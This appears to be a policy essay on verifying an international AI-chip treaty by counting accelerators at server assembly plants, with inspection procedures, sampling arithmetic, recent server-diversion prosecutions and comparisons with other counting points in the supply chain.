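A missile fills a railcar, but a GB300 tray fits in the back of a car and a bare accelerator fits in a coat pocket, so a guard looking only for long vehicles would miss both. Server plants also have many exits, including loading docks, staff doors and the gate where lorries collect scrap.

The volumes are much larger too. In the invented example, Palo Bajo Racks shipped an average of 1,200 GPUs a day in its first quarter. At that rate, it would take 17 days to ship as many GPUs as Iran had centrifuges installed in June 2025. The plant received about 300 trays a day and sent out about 17 racks.

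Under the INF Treaty, a single SS-20 leaving Votkinsk would have been a violation, but accelerators leave a server plant legally all day, so inspectors can't judge compliance by seeing one. They have to compare numbers, as the monitors did under START I, but for thousands of small units.

Most missile plants have one customer, the state, but a server plant may build Nvidia racks for one cloud company beside custom machines for a competitor. Neither company wants inspectors to leave with its design or delivery schedule. Inspection at the Votkinsk plant's gate protected secrets well because inspectors stayed out of the workshops. Watching a server plant's loading docks could work the same way for racks, but it would be much less reliable for trays and loose accelerators, which are the items somebody would steal.

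### A visit to Palo Bajo Racks

Suppose Ruritania tells the international body that a clerk entered one delivery of 250 trays twice and that the matter is closed. The body could ask to see the serial numbers. If that is true, the same 250 numbers will appear twice in the receiving log. If a second 250 trays arrived and then disappeared, the log will list another 250 numbers, unless somebody has changed it. The supplier's shipping log would show whether somebody had.

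Every visit should start with a written question like this, because the question determines which records inspectors need and which rooms they can skip. An unmatched shipment code could prompt such a question, as could a plant that appears in other companies' returns but files none itself. The body should also be able to make some routine visits to plants chosen by lot, to check whether their stock matches their returns. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA no such right at a manufacturing workshop.

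A day's notice would suit inspections of old records. It is too long for stock checks, because a lorry could bring 250 trays from a sister plant overnight. Two hours would be better for those, and the nuclear rules already allow such short notice at some sites. Inspectors would need to live in the region and already hold visas.

When the notice arrives, the plant should stop moving accelerators and send the body a list of every serial number on site. The inspectors should choose which numbers to check only after they receive the list, because a plant that knew the sample first would only have to make sure that those trays were present. Sister plants within a day's drive should send their lists at the same time.

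Inspectors would then check the list against the trays in both directions, much as an auditor checks a warehouse. They would pick numbers from the list and ask to see the matching trays, which would expose units that exist only on paper. They would also pick trays from the shelves, the test floor and the repair bench and look for them on the list, which would expose accelerators that the plant never declared.

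The most useful records would be the receiving, shipping and scrap logs, the storeroom's record of consigned goods, and the test log, which records each tray when it first runs. The test hall's electricity bills are a rough check on all of them. If the plant declared 1,500 racks but used enough electricity to test 2,500, inspectors would ask why, but they would need to know how long each customer's tests last before drawing any conclusion.

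The inspectors should also use attestation to check that some of the labels are genuine. They could connect, say, 30 of the sampled trays to the plant's own test station and send each GPU a fresh random number to sign with its internal key. A recorded answer from another day would not match the new number. This test works only if the chip designer has kept the keys safe and the GPU model supports attestation.

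### What stays covered

The inspectors do not need to know how a board works or how much the customer paid for it. The plant could cover customers' names on crates, the layout of custom boards, the settings of soldering machines and the screens of test stations. It would have to leave the serial labels visible, along with anything that shows how many accelerators are on a board. If the customer considers even that number secret, the plant could disclose it under a code for the model, as it would for a prototype in its return.

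A shrouded cabinet could hide 72 undeclared GPUs. An inspector could ask staff to lift a corner of the shroud to show a label, or to slide out one tray chosen at random. Staff should not fetch trays from a closed room, since the inspector could not see which tray they picked up.

Some rooms may have to stay closed to inspectors, such as a laboratory where engineers work on next year's rack. Inspectors could watch only the laboratory's door, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. The plant would declare how many accelerators were inside, and the inspectors would seal the other exits and check anything that came in or out during the visit. They could verify the declared number only if the firm at some point emptied the room or let in one inspector whom both sides trusted.

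A scanner like CargoScan would work well for sealed pallets. The image could be sharp enough to count the trays in a crate but too coarse to trace the circuits on a board. The plant should be able to examine the machine beforehand and delete each image once both sides have recorded the count.

Photographs cause similar arguments. The plant's staff could take them with a camera that both sides had checked and keep them under joint seal until the question is settled. The Iranian case shows the risk of leaving the only copy in the host country. A second copy stored abroad, encrypted so that opening it requires keys from both the plant and the inspecting body, would remain available if relations broke down.

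### How many serial numbers to read

Suppose a plant declares 10,000 trays and 100 of them, or 1 per cent, do not exist. The inspectors draw 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those trays. The first number has a 9,900 in 10,000 chance of belonging to a real tray. If it does, 9,899 real trays remain among 9,999, and so on. The chance that all 300 are real is

(9,900 ÷ 10,000) × (9,899 ÷ 9,999) × … × (9,601 ÷ 9,701) ≈ 0.047

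so the inspectors have a 95.3 per cent chance of finding at least one missing tray. A quick approximation, 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, gives 0.049, or 95.1 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how many units are missing:

| Missing from 10,000 declared | Chance that a check of 300 finds at least one | Check needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
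| 50 | 78% | About 580 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

The chance of finding a missing tray depends much less on the declared total than on the share that is missing. If 1 per cent of a million declared trays did not exist, a check of 300 would find at least one of the missing trays about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors could also split the check into three visits of 100 trays. The overall chance would be about the same if the same share stayed missing, and the plant would have to be ready for three surprise visits.

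If inspectors find one tray missing in a sample of 300, they know the list is wrong but have little idea how wrong. The true number missing from 10,000 could plausibly be from one to about 180, so they would then have to count everything.

Inspectors hardly need sampling at the rack plant. Palo Bajo's books showed only 850 trays in stock, which a small team could count in a day. Sampling is more useful for goods that have left. Suppose the manager had hidden the loss by adding 250 invented trays to the shipping records, for a total of 27,250. If inspectors chose 300 trays at random from those records and looked for them at the several data centres listed, they would have about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

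A tolerance of 72 GPUs is much harder to enforce this way. It equals 18 trays, and inspectors would have to find more than 4,000 of the 27,000 trays to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size. Matching every shipment on paper is the only practical way to look for such small losses. The sample then tests whether the records have been falsified, but it can reliably detect only large falsifications.

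All these figures assume that the inspectors choose at random, that the plant cannot pass off one tray as another, and that inspectors treat any tray they can't find as missing. If the plant could simply say that any tray it can't produce is with a customer, it would defeat the check, so each such claim would need its own shipping record and a call to the customer.

### When inspectors would have to stay

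An inspector who visited Palo Bajo Racks for one day would see only the GPUs then in stock, roughly 3 per cent of the number that passed through in three months. The inspector would have to rely on the plant's records for the rest, so the value of occasional visits depends on the quality of the independent records available to check the plant's against.

Records for most Nvidia hardware are fairly good, because each firm in the supply chain keeps its own. With the quarterly count and a few surprise visits a year to each large plant, a thief or dishonest manager would have to deceive several companies at once. Smaller plants would benefit from a visit every year or two.

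Resident inspectors make sense where one government or one company controls every record in the chain. For Huawei's accelerators, a few visits a year would mostly test whether the Chinese records agreed with each other. China would have much the same problem checking American records if packaging followed server assembly to the United States. Resident inspectors could also replace visiting ones at a plant whose count had repeatedly failed to balance, until it had balanced for about a year.

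Resident inspectors at server plants would work differently from the teams at Votkinsk. Searching every bag and van for an object as small as an accelerator would need something like airport security, so a daily stock count would be simpler. A resident team could watch trays arrive and racks leave, read the serial numbers at both docks, and count what remained on the shelves each evening. If someone took a tray out in a car, the team would notice that night rather than at the end of the quarter.

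Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Ten resident inspectors at each of 50 large plants, at an assumed $300,000 a year each for pay, housing and travel, would cost $150 million a year. That is about 0.1 per cent of the world's server revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Finding 500 people who can read a stock ledger and whom both Washington and Beijing would accept could take longer than finding the money.

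Some countries would have less reason than others to consent to inspections. China might accept American inspectors at a plant in Shenzhen in exchange for Chinese inspectors in Texas, as the Soviet Union accepted them at Votkinsk in exchange for its own inspection post in Utah. Mexico and Malaysia have no rival whose factories they want to inspect, so they would need another reason to agree, perhaps assured access to the accelerators their plants assemble.

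A host government can also send resident inspectors home. The other parties would know the same day, sooner than they could learn from any return. The IAEA thought it could tolerate losing three to four weeks in Iran, but that would be too long here. In three weeks at its usual rate, Palo Bajo Racks would ship about 25,000 GPUs that nobody outside Ruritania had counted.

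## What an assembly declaration would miss

Returns and inspections account for accelerators only while they are inside a declared plant. An accelerator can disappear earlier, on its way from the packaging plant, or an undeclared workshop can mount it on a board. It can also leave a declared plant in a properly recorded server and end up with someone other than the buyer on the paperwork. Most recent prosecutions allege this last kind of diversion, which an assembly return would do least to prevent.

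### Before assembly: chips that never reach a declared plant

Suppose a packaging plant ships 112,000 accelerators to the board plant that ultimately supplies Palo Bajo Racks, and another 3,000 to an undeclared address. The board plant truthfully reports 112,000 and every later plant's figures balance, so the other 3,000 appear in no assembly return. A truthful return from the packager would expose them because it would include the undeclared address. If the packager lied, the assembly returns would contain no sign of it.

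A similar case came to light further up the supply chain in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies.

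An assembly declaration would have shown nothing while the silicon was in storage. Once Chinese plants had packaged it and mounted it on boards, their declarations should have counted the accelerators, provided that Beijing declared the plants. The declarations would not have identified who made the silicon, but if the total was far more than Chinese fabrication plants could have produced, other governments would have had grounds to ask where the rest came from.

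News reports of smuggled "chips" often concern hardware that has already been assembled. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced a complaint alleging that two Chinese nationals illegally sent chips to China through Malaysia. If the goods in such a case are graphics cards, which the trade also calls GPUs or chips, the plant that assembled them would have counted them in its output, and the loss happened afterward. No board plant would have counted bare packages.

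### At assembly: repair shops and rebuilt gaming cards

Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI hardware. Two of them, both in Shenzhen, said they mostly fixed H100s, along with the older A100 and other models. One claimed to repair up to 500 AI chips a month and the other up to 200. The larger firm tested repairs under data-centre conditions in a room that could hold 256 servers.

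The draft entry on repair would cover these shops. They do not seem to be hiding, since they need to attract customers, and a Chinese government that had joined a treaty could find them easily.

Repair does not add to the world's stock of accelerators, so a count of first mountings can leave it out. The volume is also small. At their claimed maximum, the two firms would handle 8,400 accelerators a year, against about 5.4 million in the GB200 and GB300 racks that Morgan Stanley expected for 2026. However, a treaty limit applies to much smaller groups of accelerators. The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers starts monitoring at 16 H100s, and the Shenzhen test room would hold 2,048 GPUs if filled with eight-GPU servers. At the speed the draft assumes for an H100, that many could perform 10^24 operations, the level at which its ban begins, in under six days. The test room therefore deserves more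 of an inspector's attention than the repair bench.

The number of repairs also helps show how many accelerators a country has. US rules had barred sales of the H100 to China since 2022, so most of those being repaired had presumably arrived despite the ban. If one accelerator in ten needs repair each year, 8,400 repairs imply a fleet of 84,000, or twice that if the rate is one in twenty. Both failure rates are guesses and the firms gave maximum figures, but an international body with returns from all the repair shops could make a much better estimate and compare it with China's register of data centres.

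Other workshops rebuild consumer hardware. In November 2023 Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that factories in China were dismantling thousands of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards and moving the GPU and memory to new boards that fit in servers. Later versions have 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the rebuilt cards.

The draft entries would miss the conversion of gaming cards for servers even if China reported everything required, because they exclude gaming cards like the RTX 4090. That card has a total processing performance of about 5,300, above the draft threshold of 4,800, so the entries could cover these conversions by including any chip over the threshold that is mounted on a board designed for servers. The workshop that converts the card would then have to report it, while ordinary makers of gaming PCs would stay exempt.

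On paper, 5,000 of these cards have the computing power of about 1,700 H100s and could reach 10^24 operations in a week. In practice they would need much longer, because gaming cards lack the fast direct links that let H100s share one large calculation. A few thousand converted cards are a weak substitute for an H100 cluster, but they are far above a 16-chip threshold, and a state might well try to use them if it could get nothing better.

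### A centrifuge contractor outside the list

The nuclear system's own list would not have covered one factory that supplied Libya's weapons programme. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who ran a secret trade in centrifuge technology, supplied the programme through companies in several countries, including Scomi Precision Engineering, near Kuala Lumpur. Malaysian police reported in February 2004 that an associate of Khan, B. S. A. Tahir, had arranged the work, and that Scomi shipped four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya to the Italian port of Taranto and found parts from Scomi on board.

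Scomi had a contract worth about $3.4 million for 14 kinds of component, including centrifuge casings and molecular pumps, which help keep a vacuum around the spinning rotor. Published accounts do not list rotor tubes among its products, and the company did not assemble centrifuges. For centrifuges, Annex I covers only the manufacture of rotor tubes and assembly, so on its wording Malaysia would not have had to declare the factory.

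Malaysia had no Additional Protocol at the time and signed one only in November 2005, two years after the seizure. Had a protocol been in force, the export declaration would have given the IAEA the better chance of learning about Scomi. Annex II includes centrifuge casings and molecular pumps, so Malaysia would have had to report the shipments each quarter.

That report would have depended on Scomi recognising what it was making, but the company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. An official compiling the export declaration would have had no reason to ask such a firm unless somebody had compared its drawings with the list. A metal shop that makes server cases is in much the same position.

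Annex I left out casings on the reasoning that a centrifuge is useless without its rotor, and the rotor's maker would have to be declared. That works only if the rotor maker's country has a protocol in force. Libya, where the centrifuges were to run, did not have one either. The draft entries for servers rely on the accelerator in the same way. This is safer, because only a few companies can make accelerators and many can make cases, but it still fails if the board plant is in a country that files nothing.

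### After assembly: servers that go on to somebody else

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men associated with Supermicro with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice identified them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Supermicro is not a defendant and said the alleged conduct broke its own policies (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

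The indictment alleges that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be their end user. Many were assembled in the United States, then went to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, to the Southeast Asian company, and from there to China.

The Justice Department's release gives $2.5 billion as the value of what the company bought. It says that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and gives no total for the rest. Press accounts, including AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), tend to describe the whole $2.5 billion as the value of the alleged diversion.

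Three other cases are similar. Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, allegedly told suppliers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that three other people ordered servers in the names of Thai companies and meant to send them to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). Singapore has charged several firms and their managers with misleading Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use the servers they bought (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chips case*).

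| Case | Size, according to prosecutors | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro-linked, New York | $2.5bn bought; at least $510m diverted in about three weeks | Sun pleaded guilty in October; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang had not appeared in court |
| Earthmade, California | More than $300m | Lui under indictment on three counts since the end of September |
| Thai orders, Georgia | 750 servers for about $170m, and a later attempt to order 500 more; neither sale went through | Three people facing charges since March |
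| Aperia and others, Singapore | 917 servers resold for more than $100m | Five people and six companies facing charges; next hearing for the newest defendants on 4 January 2027 |

Sun has pleaded guilty, but the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. The court will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027, which the other accounts of the plea do not mention. In a separate case, Taiwan indicted nine people in August over alleged exports of AI servers to China, according to *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (Slashdot, 2026), which relays an Ars Technica report. The nine reportedly include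 an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees.

The accelerators in these cases could matter to a treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the Earthmade indictment cites an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, which would contain some 14,500 GPUs if each held eight, as H100 servers commonly do. In one cluster, 14,500 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in less than a day. The true number of GPUs is probably lower, since the Supermicro-linked case also involves the newer and more expensive B200.

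### What a return would have shown in these cases

Nobody accuses the factories in these cases of secret production. An American plant that assembled the servers would have reported the right number of accelerators, and its stock would have balanced. Annex I covers what a plant makes and how much, and the declaration would have been accurate on both, so no inspector would have had cause to visit.

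The destinations field would have been more useful, but it records only the first delivery, which for many of the Supermicro servers was to the manufacturer's own facility in Taiwan. If that facility only passed on finished servers, it performed none of the four listed activities and would file nothing, so the declarations would not identify the customer. A treaty could prevent this by requiring the assembler to name the first recipient outside its own corporate group.

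Resellers cause the same problem. In the Singapore case, two companies bought the 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. A declaration from the plant that built them would have named Aperia at best. The servers went on to Malaysia, and a Singaporean minister said in March 2025 that it was unclear whether Malaysia was their final destination (The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*). Plants and verifiers can follow such sales only if each reseller files a short declaration of its own or the last owner has to register the servers.

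The field must also record the place of delivery, since the invoice may be sent somewhere else. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. But a minister told Parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there accounted for less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue.

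Apart from the question of where the servers went, a return would have helped investigators in Singapore establish what was in them. The authorities there say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. The average resale price was about $109,000, well under half that of the H100 servers in the Earthmade order, so many may have held fewer GPUs or none. If the plants had declared the accelerators in each server by serial number, investigators could have looked this up.

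A verifier would also have had a reason to ask about the unnamed company in the Supermicro-linked case. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the manufacturer's compliance staff put holds on shipments as the company's purchases grew. The staff had sales figures for only one supplier, whereas an international body would have the destinations from every assembler. It could ask the host government which of its data centres had received $2.5 billion worth of servers. If the government's register had no such site, the body could tell that something was wrong even if it did not know about the diversion to China.

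An assembly declaration's figures would have arrived late. The alleged rush of shipments ended in mid-May 2025. On a quarterly schedule, the plants would have filed by 15 July and the international body would have had the figures by 30 August, about when the manufacturer audited the buyer and more than three months before the Commerce Department inspected in December. By August, according to prosecutors, the servers had already gone to China. Prompt figures would mainly have helped stop the next shipment. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* connects the rush to an American licensing rule that was due to take effect in mid-May and that the Trump administration then scrapped. A return for that quarter would therefore at least have shown a conspicuous jump just before a legal deadline.

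Neither of the Thai orders led to a delivery. For the first, the chips' manufacturer tried to verify the buyer before the sale and could not. A quarterly return cannot replace that check, because it describes the previous quarter. An assembler that relied on its returns and relaxed its own customer checks would make diversion easier.

### When an unexplained plant counts as evidence

A declaration can still be useful without listing every accelerator, because once the parties have a baseline, anything outside it needs an explanation. A treaty body would have an easier task than the American prosecutors, who have to prove what the defendants knew and intended and so draw on emails, bank records and text messages. If inspectors found one of the 27 Earthmade servers in an unregistered building in China, they would use its serial number to trace it to the plant that built it and from there to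 Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia and China would each have to account for their part of the journey.

The same applies to a plant. In 2003 Malaysia had no duty to report Scomi's work or exports, so the parts found at Taranto did not show a breach of any reporting rule. If a protocol had been in force, the missing export report would itself have been a matter for the IAEA, whatever Scomi believed the parts were for.

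How strongly an undeclared workshop suggests a secret programme depends on how many honest firms also fail to file. Suppose a country has ten workshops in a secret programme and 200 small server builders that have never heard of the treaty. If an inspector comes across an undeclared workshop, there is about a 1 in 21 chance that it belongs to the programme, and the government can plausibly blame an oversight. If reminders and fines cut the number of honest firms that fail to file from 200 to ten, the chance rises to one in two. Getting small firms to file the one-page return would therefore make the discovery of an undeclared workshop stronger evidence of a secret programme.

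Somebody would still have to discover an undeclared plant. Reuters could report on the Shenzhen repair shops because the shops need customers and talk to journalists. A state workshop mounting accelerators for one secret data centre would not need customers or have to talk to journalists, and it might occupy a single floor of an ordinary electronics factory. The treaty would give such a workshop a reason to stay small, since each extra supplier, delivery and employee would increase the chance of somebody noticing it.

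## Assembly compared with other places to count AI chips

A hidden assembly workshop threatens a treaty only if its accelerators have gone uncounted everywhere else. Verifiers could also count AI hardware at the fabrication plants (fabs) that make the processor silicon, the factories that make high-bandwidth memory, the packaging plants that join the two, and the data centres where the finished servers run.

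The table compares these places with assembly. The times and costs for new plants come from projects in the United States. Experienced companies built or planned all of these plants, so a newcomer would probably need longer.

| Where to count | Firms and sites | Does every accelerator pass through? | Time and cost of a substitute | Ease of counting | Still unknown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
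| Chip fabrication | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips (2025); fewer than 20 plants (2024) | Yes, as one or more pieces of silicon | 4½ years, about $12bn (TSMC Arizona, 2020–24) | Wafers are easy, working chips harder | Which pieces became accelerators |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two or three firms dominate (2025) | Most do | Over 4 years, $3.9bn (SK Hynix Indiana, 2024 plan) | Stacks are easy, but their number per accelerator varies | What the stacks went into |
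| Advanced packaging | TSMC does about 90% (2026) | Yes, with rare exceptions | Over 4 years, up to $7bn (Amkor Arizona, 2025 plan) | One package is one accelerator | Who runs it, and where |
| Server assembly | About a dozen large firms in more than ten countries, plus many small builders (2026) | Nearly all, but perhaps not at a declared plant | 15 months, at most $700m (Wistron Fort Worth, 2025–26) | Easy if only the first mounting counts | Where the server goes after its first delivery |
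| Data centres | Tens of thousands of sites, about 500 of them above 10 megawatts (2023) | All that anyone uses | A building with about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s | Easy at declared sites | Sites that nobody declared |

The memory and packaging entries are for plants that companies have planned but not finished. SK Hynix, one of the main memory makers, said in April 2024 that it would spend $3.87 billion on a plant in Indiana and start mass production there in the second half of 2028. Amkor, a packaging contractor, announced its Arizona plant in late 2023. In October 2025 it raised the budget to $7 billion and said production would start in early 2028.

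### What inspectors could count at each place

Inspectors at a fab would count wafers, and would also need to know the yield, which is the share of chips on each wafer that work. Companies guard their yields as trade secrets. Suppose a fab makes 1,000 wafers with 60 large processor chips on each. It has 42,000 good chips if the yield is 70 per cent, and 48,000 if it is 80 per cent. Each GB300 GPU contains two such chips, so a disagreement of ten percentage points amounts to 3,000 GPUs.

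Fabs use some of the same processes to make AI chips and phone processors. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily distinguish AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But an AI chip gets its memory only at the packaging plant, so inspectors would have to rely on the circuits at the fab.

Fabs are attractive places to count chips mainly because there are so few. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants can run. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced fabs need to print the finest circuit patterns. A government that wanted a secret fab of this kind would have to buy its machines from ASML or find a way to do without them.

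Memory makers could count their stacks exactly, but the total would be a poor measure of the number of accelerators. An H100 uses five stacks and a GB300 GPU uses eight, so 40 million stacks could supply 8 million H100s or 5 million GB300 GPUs. Accelerators without high-bandwidth memory would not be counted. Memory figures are more useful as a ceiling, since a country that declared more accelerators than its memory supply allowed would have to explain the discrepancy.

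Packaging does best on most of the tests. It has few sites, and each package that leaves them counts as one accelerator under the definition a treaty should use. It can also be a tighter bottleneck than fabrication. In 2025 TSMC was making silicon for Nvidia in Arizona but still had to send the wafers to Taiwan for packaging. The main drawback is that a packager knows who received an accelerator but not what happened to it next.

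Limits on computing ultimately apply in data centres. Counting the chips in a declared data centre is simple, but the difficulty is finding undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues consider sites with more than 100,000 H100s hard to hide and think that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

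Small sites matter because a state could spread one training run across several of them. Scher and Thiergart think a determined government could afford to split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, even if this cost 30 per cent more than using a single site. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. They also cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a site with the same computing power would need about 1.5 megawatts three years later.

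### What it takes to open an assembly plant

Nvidia announced Wistron's Texas plant in April 2025, and Wistron opened it on 21 July 2026, with volume production already under way. The often-quoted cost of $700 million is probably too high, because Evertiq's *Wistron opens Texas facility to produce Nvidia AI systems* (2026) describes the plant as part of a $700 million commitment to advanced manufacturing in the United States, which may include other projects. The plant has 324,000 square feet of space (about 30,000 square metres) and more than 500 employees, and Wistron planned to double its workforce there by the end of the year.

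TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 with a budget of about $12 billion and began volume production in late 2024. The fab took more than three times as long as the Wistron plant and cost at least 17 times as much.

The difference is larger after accounting for output. Evertiq reports that the Wistron plant is working up to tens of thousands of boards a month. At the low end, 20,000 boards carry 40,000 GPUs. The racks that Morgan Stanley expected for 2026 need about 225,000 boards a month, which five to twelve plants could supply if each made 20,000 to 50,000. Twelve plants would cost at most $8.4 billion, less than TSMC first budgeted for one fab. Other factories would still have to build the trays and racks.

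A plant is also cheap compared with the goods that pass through it. At $3 million to $4 million a rack, $700 million buys about 200 racks, and even at 20,000 boards a month the plant could mount the GPUs for them in eleven days. A government that could afford the accelerators for a secret project could therefore easily afford a plant to assemble them.

### Thin margins and moving factories

High barriers to entry usually allow high profits. TSMC's gross margin in 2025 was close to 60 per cent, compared with about 2.7 per cent for an ODM on a GB300 rack. Even a 10 per cent margin on consignment work would be far below TSMC's. Customers can evidently get much the same assembly work from several firms.

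Thin margins could make assemblers sensitive to the cost of a treaty. On a rack worth $3.5 million, a gross margin of 2.7 per cent is about $95,000. A plant that shipped 6,000 racks a year would earn a gross profit of about $570 million, and ten resident inspectors at $300,000 each would cost about half a per cent of that. Delays could cost more. If the assembler has paid for the accelerators and borrows at 6 per cent a year, each week that a finished rack waits for an inspector costs about $4,000 in interest, or 4 per cent of the gross profit on it. Inspectors should therefore avoid holding up shipments.

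Tariffs and customers' wishes have moved assembly work to Mexico and Texas, and a reporting duty is likely to move far less. A move between two treaty members would change only which government files the return. A move to a non-member would take the plant out of the count, but the plant would have trouble getting accelerators to assemble. Under Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty. The article also restricts sales of equipment for making AI chips, but this would hardly affect assembly, which uses the same kind of soldering lines as other electronics factories.

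### Why liquid cooling is a weaker barrier than it looks

Few firms have the test halls and experienced workers to build liquid-cooled racks by the thousand. Cloud companies will not give large orders to a supplier that lacks them, so a dozen firms still do most of the work despite the low margins.

A secret project needs much less. A state that wanted 5,000 GB300 GPUs for one hidden site would need 2,500 boards, which the Fort Worth plant could make in four days, and 1,250 trays. At two to three hours a tray, ten crews working 40 hours a week would take six to ten weeks, plus time to repair trays that failed. If Nvidia is right that a Vera Rubin tray takes five minutes to assemble, one crew could assemble 1,250 of them in under three weeks.

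The secret project can also skip the expensive test hall. A commercial plant has to test its racks before shipping them, but a state building for itself can test them in the hidden data centre, which needs the power and cooling anyway. It also has no customers, so it can tolerate slow work or the failure of a tenth of its trays. Or it could avoid liquid cooling. Scher and Thiergart note that air can cool some H100s, and 625 servers with eight GPUs each would provide the same number of GPUs, though slower ones.

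The hardest part of secret assembly would be making the boards. Soldering a large package takes skill, and an Nvidia board also needs Nvidia's design, firmware and test software, as well as the board's other chips. A thief with loose Nvidia GPUs would struggle to get all of these. A state using its own companies' accelerators would already have the equivalents, and it could also hide a plant most easily.

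Assembly is therefore a chokepoint for commercial supply, but not for a government that wants only a few thousand accelerators. A verifier can expect large assemblers to account for nearly all the hardware that companies sell openly, but their returns don't rule out assembly elsewhere.

### What the verification proposals ask for

The earliest of these proposals, Baker's (2023) *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concentrates on the chips themselves. It considers verification through mechanisms built into chips, with inspections to confirm that the mechanisms are present and intact. An appendix on accounting for AI chips covers three kinds of cheating: moving advanced chips to undeclared places, hosting them there, and tampering with them at known places. Server factories matter most for the first kind, since they decide where new accelerators are sent.

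Baker also found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all replaced weaker ones, and recommends that states start with an incomplete system they can expand quickly. An assembly declaration would suit this approach because it is cheap, uses records companies already keep, and does not depend on new chips.

Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of production facilities, a chain of custody in which firms document the transfer and storage of components, and inspections of fabs that include inventory audits. Assemblers store and transfer accelerators, so a chain of custody that left them out would have a gap. But the choice of facilities for the registry would depend on an assessment of current bottlenecks, and assembly might not qualify. When they summarise how to track new chips, they start with the fabs and say only that chips "undergo further development" before going to data centres.

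Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier check the location and owner of random samples of AI chips, from manufacture until destruction, to show that nobody has gathered large numbers of them into undeclared clusters. Small users might be exempt. They do not single out any stage in that period, and their proposal would work without assembly returns if inspectors could get a complete list of chips from another source, such as the packagers. They treat information from data-centre suppliers, who make many specialised parts besides chips, only as a supplement.

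The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, mostly covers what happens after delivery. Harack, Trager and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require states to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. The researchers deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss, so verifiers would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If that assumption holds, chips will be harder to find at their destination, and counting them on the way there will be more valuable.

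The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest. It lists assembly among the activities to monitor and would require every new AI chip to be tracked until it is installed in a declared facility. A plant that the international body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council could also limit how many the world makes each year.

Some of the draft's other rules would be hard to apply to a busy factory. Its article on existing chips requires 14 days' notice of any planned AI chip transfer and approval before the transfer starts. Palo Bajo Racks, the invented plant, ships about 17 racks a day, so it would always have about 240 racks waiting for permission unless it could get a whole schedule approved in advance. Broken chips would count as working ones until the body had certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without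 authorisation. Those rules would help with scrap and repair shops, but the annexes would have to specify how a factory should handle the hundreds of faulty trays it returns each quarter.

### Assembly as the main counting point

A count at assembly covers accelerators that are about to become usable, whereas a count at packaging includes chips that may sit in a warehouse for a year, as hundreds of thousands of H200s and H20s did in 2025. An assembly count also includes any accelerator that reaches a declared plant, even if its silicon came from an illicit source or its packager filed a false report.

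Assembly is also the last stage at which a few companies hold most of the hardware, before the servers go to thousands of data centres. Unlike a packager, the assembler can link each accelerator to a board, a tray, a rack and an address. Inspectors would learn fewer valuable secrets in a server plant than in a fab, where the manufacturing process itself is secret.

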